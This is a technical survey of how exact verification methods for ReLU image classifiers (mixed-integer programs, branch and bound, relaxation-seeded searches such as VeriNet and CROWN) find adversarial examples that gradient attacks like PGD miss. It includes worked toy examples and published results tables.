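# Searching activation patterns for counterexamples that gradient attacks miss

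## Why a violation can exist and an attack still fail

Neural network verification checks whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given region. Most commonly, the network is an image classifier, the region contains all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the requirement is that the label stays the same. An input in the region that breaks the requirement is called a counterexample or, for image classifiers, an adversarial example. Attacks search for counterexamples quickly, usually by following gradients, while verifiers, which are slow, try to prove that none exists. Since 2017, researchers have also developed methods that use verification techniques to find counterexamples. These methods split the problem by which neurons are on or off and search the pieces.

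### The margin and the three outcomes

The networks are ReLU networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The allowed region C is usually a box around an image, in which each pixel's value may change by at most ε.

The margin f(x) expresses the requirement as a single number. For a classifier, it is the score of the correct label minus the score of some other label, and the user repeats the test for each other label. The property holds at x when f(x) is positive and is violated when f(x) is negative. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or", can be reduced to this form by adding a few layers to the end of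 the network. The sign of the smallest value of f over C then determines whether C contains a violation.

If someone finds an x in C with f(x) < 0, the property is violated, and one run of the network confirms it. If a verifier shows that f stays positive on all of C, the property is proved. If neither happens, the answer is unknown. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifier sound if it reports "holds" only when the property does hold, and complete if it also never answers "unknown" and never reports a false violation. A complete verifier needs exact arithmetic and enough time to meet this definition, and in practice it often runs out of time.

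Even for small networks, it is common for an image to be neither successfully attacked nor proved safe. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such hard instances on networks that verifiers otherwise handle well, where the attacks find no counterexample and the best verifier finds no proof. The network's true robustness lies between the share of images that a verifier can prove safe and the share that survive attack, and the hard instances make up the gap. When an attack fails on one of these images, the image may be safe, or it may have a counterexample that the attack did not reach.

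### How gradient attacks work, and two known defects

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Written for the margin, one step is

x ← Π( x − α · sign(∇f(x)) ).

The gradient ∇f(x) gives the direction in which each pixel raises the margin. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount α the other way, and the projection Π puts any pixel that has left the box back on its edge. The attacker repeats this for some tens or hundreds of steps, then starts again from another random point in the box. (Many implementations climb a loss function such as cross-entropy instead of descending the margin itself. The idea is the same.)

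The case for trusting PGD comes largely from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that their runs never reached.

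PGD also failed for more mundane reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to move in. On one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made PGD work far better.

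Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become a standard test. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far, run on cross-entropy
- the same method on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine targets
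- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and queries the network 5,000 times

AutoAttack's gradient-based runs take 100 steps each. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence and said explicitly that it is not the ultimate attack.

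A related defect is gradient masking, where the network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on it. Some defences used operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient exploded or vanished. The researchers built attacks for each case and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of gradient masking: a single large step beats many small ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed, or attacks still fail when the allowed region is much larger.

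### A violation that correct gradients miss

Repairing the gradients does not settle the matter, because an attack with perfect gradients can still walk the wrong way. The following margin, constructed for illustration, has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 0.7 + 0.5x − 6.5 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 13 ReLU(x − 0.7).

| Range of x | ReLU(x − 0.5) | ReLU(x − 0.7) | f(x) on this range | Lowest value |
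|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 | off | off | 0.7 + 0.5x | 0.2, at x = −1 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | on | off | 3.95 − 6x | −0.25, at x = 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 1 | on | on | 7x − 5.15 | −0.25, at x = 0.7 |

The property is violated in a narrow valley around x = 0.7, between about 0.658 and 0.736, which is 4% of the interval. From any start below 0.5, the margin falls towards the left, so descent ends at x = −1, where f = 0.2, whatever the step size. Starts above 0.5, a quarter of the interval, reach f(0.7) = −0.25 if the steps are small, but a step longer than 0.2 can move the input back over the hump. With one input, random restarts largely solve this problem, since the probability that twenty of them all miss the valley is 0.3%.

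Now take ten such inputs and add up their margins:

F(x₁, …, x₁₀) = f(x₁) + … + f(x₁₀) + 2.5 − 0.4.

When all ten coordinates are at 0.7, the f-values sum to −2.5 and F = −0.4, which is a violation. Moving a single coordinate to −1 raises its contribution by 0.45, so F = 0.05 and the violation is gone. F is therefore negative only if every coordinate lies in the right-hand basin. Each coordinate descends independently into one of two basins, so descent can end at 1,024 points, and exactly one of them is a violation. A random start places each coordinate in the right-hand basin with probability 0.25, so it leads to the violation with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. Five hundred random restarts find it with probability about 0.05%.

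Even 100,000 restarts, the number Mądry and colleagues used, would miss this violation about nine times in ten. The final values would cluster around 3, with a thin tail reaching down to 0.05 and most likely nothing below zero. Well-clustered final values are therefore weak evidence against an isolated minimum. This example does not refute what Mądry and colleagues observed, since they studied trained networks and not a function built to defeat descent.

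Most of the warning signs for masked gradients are absent here too. The gradient of F is exact and nowhere near zero. Random sampling would almost certainly miss the violating inputs, because they fill only about two parts in 10¹⁹ of the box. If the box is widened to run from −2 to 2, small-step descent succeeds from practically every start, as it should on a healthy network. However, a gradient-free search that redraws one coordinate at a time would reveal the problem. About 7% of such draws improve on a coordinate stuck at −1, so the search can easily find ten separate improvements. This works only because F is a sum of one-input functions. In a trained network the layers mix the inputs, so there is no reason to expect that correcting them one at a time would work.

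### Searching patterns instead of inputs

The table for f suggests another way to search for counterexamples. Within each row, neither neuron switches on or off, and f is a straight line. Similarly, any ReLU network is linear in its input once the activation pattern (the list of which neurons are on and which are off) is fixed, and the inputs that produce that pattern form a region with flat sides. Finding the lowest margin within one region is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. Any counterexample in the box lies in one of these regions, and the linear program for that region is certain to return a counterexample.

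F has twenty neurons and so 2²⁰, or about a million, conceivable patterns. Many are empty, since no x is both below 0.5 and above 0.7. Each coordinate has three possible patterns, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 non-empty pieces. The linear program finds the violation in 1,024 of them, so picking a non-empty piece at random succeeds with probability 1.7%, compared with one in a million for a random start of descent. Picking pieces works better because every piece is equally likely to be chosen, while random inputs fall mostly into wide pieces. The useless left-hand piece covers three quarters of each coordinate's range but is only one of its three patterns.

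One need not list the patterns by hand. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and it can hold the whole network at once. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between known bounds l and u for all x in the box. Interval arithmetic, which carries the range of every number forward layer by layer, gives such bounds cheaply. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off; in both cases it is already linear. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and it needs one switch s. With a for the neuron's output, the constraints are

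a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l·(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting s = 0 forces a = 0 and z ≤ 0, while setting s = 1 forces a = z and z ≥ 0. A solver that minimises f under these constraints for all unstable neurons searches every pattern, at least implicitly, and finds the true minimum. This can be slow because the number of patterns can double with each unstable neuron. Zhang and colleagues note that a general-purpose solver can take hours even on a small network, unless the network's training made it easy to verify.

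### Why no method is fast on every network

The exponential running time reflects the difficulty of the problem as well as the limits of present solvers. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact solver for ReLU networks, proves that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

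*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows the link with a more recent construction that is short enough to follow in full. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and its negation has the value 1 − x. Each clause gets four neurons. Three of them compute ReLU(v − ½) for the three values v in the clause, and the network adds their outputs with weight ⅔. The fourth computes ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three values, and the network subtracts its output. If k of the three values are 1 and the rest are 0, the first three neurons add k/3 and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly ⅓ to the output g, and an unsatisfied clause adds nothing.

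Soltanalian proves that rounding inputs strictly between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1 never lowers g, so they can't make g larger than inputs of 0 and 1 can. For a formula with m clauses, the margin m/3 − ⅙ − g(x) is therefore negative somewhere in the box exactly when some assignment satisfies all m clauses, which makes finding a violation the same task as solving the formula.

Only the ReLUs make this problem hard. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it would be a linear program if every neuron passed its sum along unchanged. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single input if the network may be deep. They also show that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d)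 linear pieces. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, no method can do essentially better in the worst case than going through all the pieces.

These theorems are about the worst case, and they rule out a method that is both exact and fast on every network. Soltanalian shows that small random noise in the weights does not remove the hardness, but does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Experiments are needed to measure how often attacks miss violations in networks that people actually train.

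### Relaxation, lower bounds and the search tree

There are too many patterns to check one by one, so practical methods try to discard many at a time. They replace the network with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the real network can do and more. If the lowest margin in the easier problem is positive, the real margin is positive too.

The usual relaxation lets the switch s take any value from 0 to 1. The constraints then simplify to

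a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of a against z, these three lines enclose a triangle. The real ReLU follows the two lower sides, and the relaxation also includes every point inside. The relaxed problem is a single linear program for the whole box, with no switches.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how the triangle relaxation can tighten a bound. It has two inputs between −2 and 2 and the output y = −a − b, with a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The task is to prove that y > −5. Both neurons are unstable because their inputs range from −4 to 4. Interval arithmetic alone allows a = 4 and b = 4 together, so it yields only y ≥ −8, which is too weak. The triangles give a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2, so a + b ≤ 4 and y ≥ −4. This proves that y > −5, and −4 is also the true minimum.

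Suppose the requirement were y > −3 instead. The margin is then y + 3 and its relaxed minimum is −1, so a violation may exist. But the relaxation reaches that minimum at every point of the box, including the centre, where it sets a = b = 2 while both real neurons output 0. The true margin at the centre is 3, so the relaxation optimum there is spurious, meaning that the real network does not violate the requirement at that point.

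Branch and bound (BaB) resolves the ambiguity by splitting the problem into cases, with a neuron fixed on in one and off in the other. In the toy network, a solver can fix the first neuron on, which means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The second neuron is then always off, so y = −(x₁ + x₂). The minimum is y = −4 at x₁ = x₂ = 2, and this point is a genuine counterexample.

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole box. If it is positive, the property is proved.
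2. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and form two subproblems, one with the neuron fixed on and one with it fixed off.
3. Compute a lower bound for each subproblem, and discard every subproblem whose bound is positive.
4. Pick one of the remaining subproblems and split it in the same way, until a counterexample turns up or no subproblem is left.

The subproblems form a tree whose root is the original question, and each level down fixes one more neuron. At a leaf, every neuron is fixed, so no relaxation is needed and the lower bound is the exact minimum on one linear piece. If that minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Higher in the tree, a negative bound may come from a real violation or only from the looseness of the triangle relaxation.

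To prove a property, a verifier must reach a positive bound on every branch of this tree, preferably after few splits. Verifiers therefore usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, tends to produce a wide, shallow tree. Finding a counterexample takes only one path to a leaf that contains one, but in a network with thousands of neurons that leaf can lie thousands of levels down. Some methods avoid the descent by starting a gradient attack from the optimum of a relaxed subproblem, while others, such as beam search, follow a limited number of promising branches deep into the tree.

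## 2017 to 2019: exact solvers find adversarial examples that attacks had missed

An exact solver that runs to completion finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so it gives a fixed standard for measuring how much attacks miss. Comparing attacks with one another is less informative, because a new attack that beats an old one shows that the old one missed something, but both may have missed much more. From 2017 onwards, solvers were fast enough to provide this standard for small image classifiers.

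### The Carlini-Wagner attack against proven minimum distances

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made the first such comparison in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), describes their work as the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness. The researchers looked for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label, rather than checking whether a fixed region contained a violation.

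The researchers tested the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the size of the change to the input plus a penalty that disappears once the network outputs the wrong label. Reluplex, the exact solver, can only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so they used a binary search to find the smallest such distance. They started with zero as the lower limit and the distance of the attack's own example as the upper limit. They reduced the upper limit whenever Reluplex found a closer example and raised the lower limit whenever it proved that none existed within the distance tested. The search stopped when the limits were within 0.001 of each other, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

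The search was so slow that the network had to be tiny, with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels for each of ten images. They then repeated the searches on a second copy of the network, which they had trained on adversarial examples using the method of Mądry and colleagues.

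For changes measured by their largest effect on any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. The attack's examples lay at an average distance of 0.042, and the true minimum distance averaged 0.038. On the adversarially trained network, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the corresponding averages were 0.211 and 0.193. On both networks, the exact search improved on the attack by an average of 11.6%. For changes measured by their sum over all pixels, the improvement was 6.3% on the adversarially trained network. Only six of these searches finished on the ordinary network, too few to support a conclusion.

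Carlini and colleagues took these figures as a sign that attacks worked well and as support for Mądry's conjecture that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. But the figures were averages, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best example. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target label. In the worst cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. After a small step towards the true minimum, descent converged to it, but random steps did not help much.

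The 38 finished searches were probably not typical either. The adversarial examples found by the attack were at an average distance of 0.042 in those cases and 0.063 across all 90, so Reluplex mostly finished where an adversarial example was close by. The gap between the attack's result and the optimum is unknown for the other 52.

The Carlini-Wagner attack did worse in a comparison on fixed regions. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that splits the ranges of the inputs instead of fixing neurons. The test networks came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. ReluVal found a violation in all 40 cases known to contain one. The Carlini-Wagner attack found 6 of them from 10 random starting points and 24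 from 50. It found more with every increase in the number of starts, and 50 is not many for such small networks, so further starts would probably have found more.

The same study left out two networks because rounding errors had caused Reluplex to report false counterexamples for them. So even an exact solver's counterexamples need to be checked on the real network.

### Making the mixed-integer program fast enough

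Reluplex could not have handled thousands of images on networks of a more normal size. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used the MIP with one binary variable per unstable neuron, and found the minimum distance to an adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

Most of the gain came from better values for l and u, the bounds on each neuron's input. With tighter bounds, fewer neurons need a switch, and the triangle relaxation of those that do is smaller, so the solver can discard subproblems sooner. Tight bounds take a lot of computation, so Tjeng and colleagues computed them in stages, going through the network layer by layer. They used interval arithmetic first and stopped there if it showed that a neuron was always on or always off. For the remaining neurons, they computed the bounds again with a linear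 program that covers all earlier layers and uses the triangle relaxation.

They treated the output layer similarly. If one label's highest possible score is below another's lowest possible score, the first label can never have the highest score, so the solver can ignore it.

They tested each idea's contribution by removing one at a time on a network with 4,804 neurons. The full method took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds without the staged bounds. Computing the bounds over all valid images, instead of the small box around one image, took 58 seconds. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric bound, −M and M, as several earlier MIP verifiers had done, took 4,598 seconds (over an hour). An average of only 121 neurons were unstable per image, and for over 95% of images the solver reached an answer without splitting on any switch.

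### How many images PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues used this solver to check whole test sets of 10,000 images, allowing up to 1,200 seconds per image, and compared the results with PGD. Most of their networks were trained to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from a linear relaxation. One network was trained with a bound from a semidefinite relaxation instead, and two were trained on adversarial examples made by PGD.

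The error rates below include images that the network misclassifies even when unperturbed. The MIP found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD found one, so the difference between the two rates is the share of images that PGD missed. Each 0.01% is one image. The last column divides the number of misses by the number of images that the network classifies correctly but the MIP showed to be vulnerable.

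| Network (number of ReLUs) | Training | ε | Error found by PGD | Error found by MIP | Undecided | Images PGD missed | Share of violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional (48,064) | linear relaxation | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73% | 0.01% | 11 | 7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional (4,804) | linear relaxation | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | none | 27 | 11% |
| MNIST, small convolutional (4,804) | PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 11 | 3% |
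| MNIST, two hidden layers (400) | PGD examples | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | none | 71 | 12% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer (500) | semidefinite relaxation | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 16.45% | 285 | 28% |
| MNIST, small convolutional (4,804) | linear relaxation | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | none | 114 | 18% |
| MNIST, large convolutional (48,064) | linear relaxation | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12% | 0.07% | 442 | 34% |
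| MNIST, small convolutional (4,804) | linear relaxation | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | none | 309 | 21% |
| MNIST, small convolutional (4,804) | linear relaxation | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | none | 976 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional (6,244) | linear relaxation | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 0.36% | 161 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, residual (107,496) | linear relaxation | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 0.31% | 77 | 18% |

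Across the eleven tests, PGD missed 2,484 of 9,489 violations, or about 26%, though the rate varied widely between tests. For the small convolutional MNIST network with linear-relaxation training, the misses rose from 27 at ε = 0.1 to 976 at ε = 0.4, which was nearly 40% of all misses. Each ε had its own trained network, so the larger ε may not be the only reason for the increase.

These counts are minimums wherever the solver left images undecided, since PGD had found no adversarial examples for those images either. On the network with semidefinite training, the solver ran out of time on 1,645 images. An earlier verifier designed for that network had proved 372 of these safe, so PGD missed adversarial examples for between 285 and 1,558 images. The true number is probably nearer the lower end. Tjeng and colleagues also set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second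 layer's to zero, which barely changed the error on unaltered images. The solver then left only 3.23% of images undecided and found an adversarial error of 15.03%, close to the original network's 14.36%. If the two networks behave alike, most of the undecided images were safe.

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from a single random start per image and grouped the vulnerable images by their exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They had expected this because when the nearest example is close to the edge of the box, there is probably little room for violations, so fewer starting points lead to one. They also pointed out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the radius, which would make it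 look robust to PGD when it was not.

An exact solver with a time limit can find fewer errors than a gradient attack. The results in the table depend on Gurobi, a commercial solver. When Tjeng and colleagues tested the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1 with the free solver GLPK instead, GLPK timed out on almost 4% of images and found an error of only 3.50%, while PGD had found 4.11%.

The networks were also unusually easy to verify. Training against a relaxation makes many neurons stable, so the solver could finish even on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, where about 1,900 were unstable for an average image. The small convolutional network trained on PGD examples had 546 unstable neurons, compared with 121 in the relaxation-trained network of the same architecture. Verifying it took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5, and 300 images remained undecided. PGD may therefore miss quite a different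 share of violations on relaxation-trained networks than on others.

PGD from one random start is also a weak attack by later standards. AutoAttack, from 2020, might well have found some of the 2,484. The exact solver results from this period show that PGD missed real violations, sometimes in large numbers, but not what the best later attacks would miss.

### Why a small average gap in distance still allows missed violations

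Marro and Lombardi (2023) later provided the most favourable evidence for attacks in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each, and sampled about 2,250 images from each dataset. They ran seven attacks on every image, including PGD, Carlini-Wagner and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example that any of them found. Since PGD needs a fixed radius, they ran it at many radii to narrow down the smallest one at which it succeeded. They then computed the exact minimum distance with MIPVerify, the program that Tjeng and colleagues had released.

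The pool's distances were on average 4.1% above the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true ones (R² of 0.992 and 0.997). Marro and Lombardi concluded that a pool of attacks can replace an exact solver where a formal guarantee is not essential. The attacks also need much less computation. The main experiment, including the exact solver and test runs, took about 45,000 processor-core hours, while a faster version of the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer and was about as accurate.

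Using a variety of attacks made the estimates much more accurate. PGD alone overestimated the distance by 11% on MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10. The full pool did worst on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where it overestimated the distance by 8.8%.

A small gap in distance doesn't contradict the large number of misses that Tjeng and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose that the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at distance d, and that the attack finds one at (1 + g)d. At a fixed radius ε, the attack misses the violation if d is within the radius and (1 + g)d is not, which means

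ε/(1 + g) < d ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1 and a gap of 4%, the attack misses every image whose true distance lies between about 0.096 and 0.1. If the true distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, it misses about 4% of the images with a violation, and an attack with PGD's gap of 11% misses about 10%. But if half of the images with a violation have a true distance between 0.096 and 0.1, the attack with the 4% gap misses half of them. The number of violations an attack misses therefore depends on how many images have a true distance just below the radius, as well as on its average gap.

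A small average gap can also include a few large ones. If the attack finds the exact distance on nine images in ten and overestimates it by 40% on the tenth, the average gap is again 4%. With the same even spread of distances, the attack then misses about 3% of violations, but some of these have a true distance of only 0.072, well inside the radius. The digit 9 in Carlini and colleagues' experiment was such a case.

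Marro and Lombardi also reported that the pool came within 1/255 of the true distance for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. That is the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image, but it is a loose tolerance for CIFAR-10, where they used a radius of only 2/255 for adversarial training. An attack within the tolerance could still overshoot the true distance by half that radius.

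Their averages cover only the images for which the solver proved the minimum. This excluded 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, including 44% of those for one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. If attacks also do worse on the images that are hard for the solver, the true average gap is larger than the reported one.

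## 2018 to 2026: starting an attack from the optimum of a relaxed subproblem

A verifier can look for counterexamples long before its search ends. Each relaxed subproblem it solves yields a lower bound and an input, the relaxation optimum. Running the real network on that input takes very little compute and may show that it is a counterexample. If it is not, a gradient attack can still start from it.

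### Checking the linear program's optimum

The one-input margin f, which traps gradient descent at x = −1, shows why this can work. On the interval from −1 to 1, the input of the first neuron ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 and that of the second from −1.7 to 0.3. Since f subtracts the first neuron's output, the relaxed problem makes that output as large as the triangle allows, which is 0.25(x + 1). It makes the second neuron's output as small as possible, which is max(0, x − 0.7). The relaxed margin is therefore

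−0.925 − 1.125x + 13 max(0, x − 0.7).

This function falls to its minimum of −1.7125 at x = 0.7 and then climbs steeply. The real margin there is −0.25, so solving a single linear program finds the violation without descent or splitting.

The same happens in F, the sum of ten such functions. The linear program treats the ten inputs independently and sets each to 0.7, where the relaxed margin is −15.025 and the real one is −0.4. Gradient descent from random starts almost always misses this violation. The gradient of f at x = 0 reflects only the gentle upward slope nearby, while the upper side of the triangle depends on the first neuron's whole range, including the part beyond the hump.

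Bunel and colleagues built this check into branch and bound. Their algorithm computes both a lower and an upper bound on the minimum margin of each subproblem, and it stops as soon as an upper bound falls below zero. Any input in the subproblem gives a valid upper bound, so the algorithm can use any method to choose one. Three of their five variants sampled inputs at random, and the other two ran the network at the solution of the linear program. By contrast, the earlier solver Planet returned a counterexample only after it had fixed every neuron on or off.

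Their experiments don't show how much the linear program's solution helped, because the two groups of variants also differed in how they chose splits and computed the bounds on each neuron. The linear programs were also slow to solve. Each took more than two seconds on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, so a one-hour limit allowed fewer than 1,800 of them. On a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs, each took 0.17 seconds.

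### VeriNet: gradient descent from a spurious solution

Henriksen and Lomuscio added the gradient search in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020). Henriksen's earlier master's thesis, which has the same title, explains the idea by comparing it with Neurify, a 2018 verifier that also ran the network on the linear program's solution but went straight to splitting if the solution was spurious. Henriksen reasoned that a true counterexample might lie close to a spurious one, since the linear constraints are meant to approximate the network's behaviour.

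The resulting verifier, VeriNet, repeats the following steps on each subproblem:

1. Carry linear bounds forward through the network, so that a linear function of the input bounds the margin against each wrong label.
2. For each wrong label, ask a linear-program solver for an input at which this relaxed margin is zero or negative. If no label has one, the subproblem is safe.
3. Run the real network on each input that the solver returns, and stop if one is a counterexample.
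4. Otherwise, start gradient descent on the real margin from that input, using Adam, a method that adapts its step sizes. After every step, clip the input back to the box and test it.
5. If descent reaches its step limit or stops making progress, split the neuron whose relaxation error affects the output bounds most, and treat both halves in the same way.

The solver in step 2 only has to find an input that violates the relaxed property, so the seed may not be the exact optimum of the relaxation. The clipping in step 4 keeps the input inside the box but does not enforce the neuron states fixed by earlier splits, so descent can leave the subproblem where it started. This is harmless because a violation anywhere in the box is a counterexample.

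Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with Neurify on three fully connected MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, using 1,350 combinations of image and radius. The two verifiers established that 810 cases were safe and 453 were unsafe. VeriNet took less than a second to find each of the 453 counterexamples and had to split in only one case. Neurify reached the one-hour limit on several of the unsafe cases. If each of those timeouts is counted as 3,600 seconds, VeriNet was 4,068 times faster in total on the unsafe cases.

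Henriksen and Lomuscio attributed almost all of this speed-up to the local search, which is plausible because VeriNet hardly ever split. But the factor of 4,068 depends heavily on the time limit, because a few timeouts outweigh hundreds of quick successes. Neurify also ran no descent, so the comparison shows the value of adding descent to a verifier, not of starting it from a relaxed solution. PGD from random points might have found the same 453 counterexamples just as quickly. Another 81 cases timed out in both verifiers, and some of those may contain violations that descent from the seeds did not find.

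The advantage was smaller on the convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. At the largest radius, VeriNet found counterexamples for 19 of 50 images and left the other 31 undecided, while Neurify found counterexamples for 12. Neurify was a weak baseline here because it skipped the convolutional layers when it began splitting and often stopped with a numerical error. On a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, which Neurify could not handle, VeriNet found counterexamples for 23 of 50 images at the largest radius and left 27 undecided.

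### Seeds from faster bounds

Solving a linear program at every node is too slow for large networks, so later verifiers compute lower bounds by other means. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) solves a dual problem on a graphics processor. A dual method removes some of the constraints, adds a weighted penalty for violating them, and adjusts the weights step by step. Every set of weights gives a valid lower bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them whenever the bound is good enough. With this method, the paper's verifier processes batches of 100 to 1,600 subproblems at once, starting with those that have the lowest bounds.

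Each step of the dual method produces an input that minimises the Lagrangian for the current dual variables. De Palma and colleagues ran the network on the last such input to get an upper bound, but did not start a descent from it. Because they stopped before the dual variables converged, this input lies in the box but is usually not the optimum of the relaxed problem. Their verifier cut average verification times by factors of up to 50, but that speedup comes from the whole system, including new bounds and a new splitting rule.

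Bound propagation is faster again. It works backwards from the output and replaces each unstable neuron with a straight line: an upper line if the neuron lowers the margin, and a lower line if it raises it. Once it has reached the input layer, only a linear bound is left:

f(x) ≥ w·x + b for every x in the box.

If x0 is the original image and each pixel may change by at most ε, then

w·x = w·x0 + Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x0ᵢ) ≥ w·x0 − ε Σ |wᵢ|,

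because no term of the sum can be lower than −ε|wᵢ|. The two sides are equal when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its weight:

xᵢ = x0ᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ).

If wᵢ = 0, pixel i can take any value in its range. The formula looks like a single PGD step of size ε from the original image, with w in place of the gradient. The gradient describes the network at one point, whereas w comes from lines that hold over the whole box.

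For f, bound propagation can drop the second neuron from the calculation by using zero as its lower line. CROWN, a widely used form of bound propagation, does this whenever a neuron's range extends further below zero than above it, as it does here. The bound is then −0.925 − 1.125x, with a minimum of −2.05 at x = 1. The real margin there is 1.85, so this optimum is spurious. But x = 1 is on the right side of the hump, and descent in small steps from there reaches the violation at 0.7. In F, the formula sets all ten inputs to 1 at once, and descent takes all ten to 0.7. A PGD step of the same size from x = 0 would go to −1, the wrong end of the interval.

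The verifier α,β-CROWN is also based on bound propagation. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines (α) and the Lagrange multipliers for the neurons it has fixed by splitting (β). *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced the β multipliers. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the program now also adds constraints called cutting planes to tighten the bounds, and uses a MIP formulation on smaller networks.

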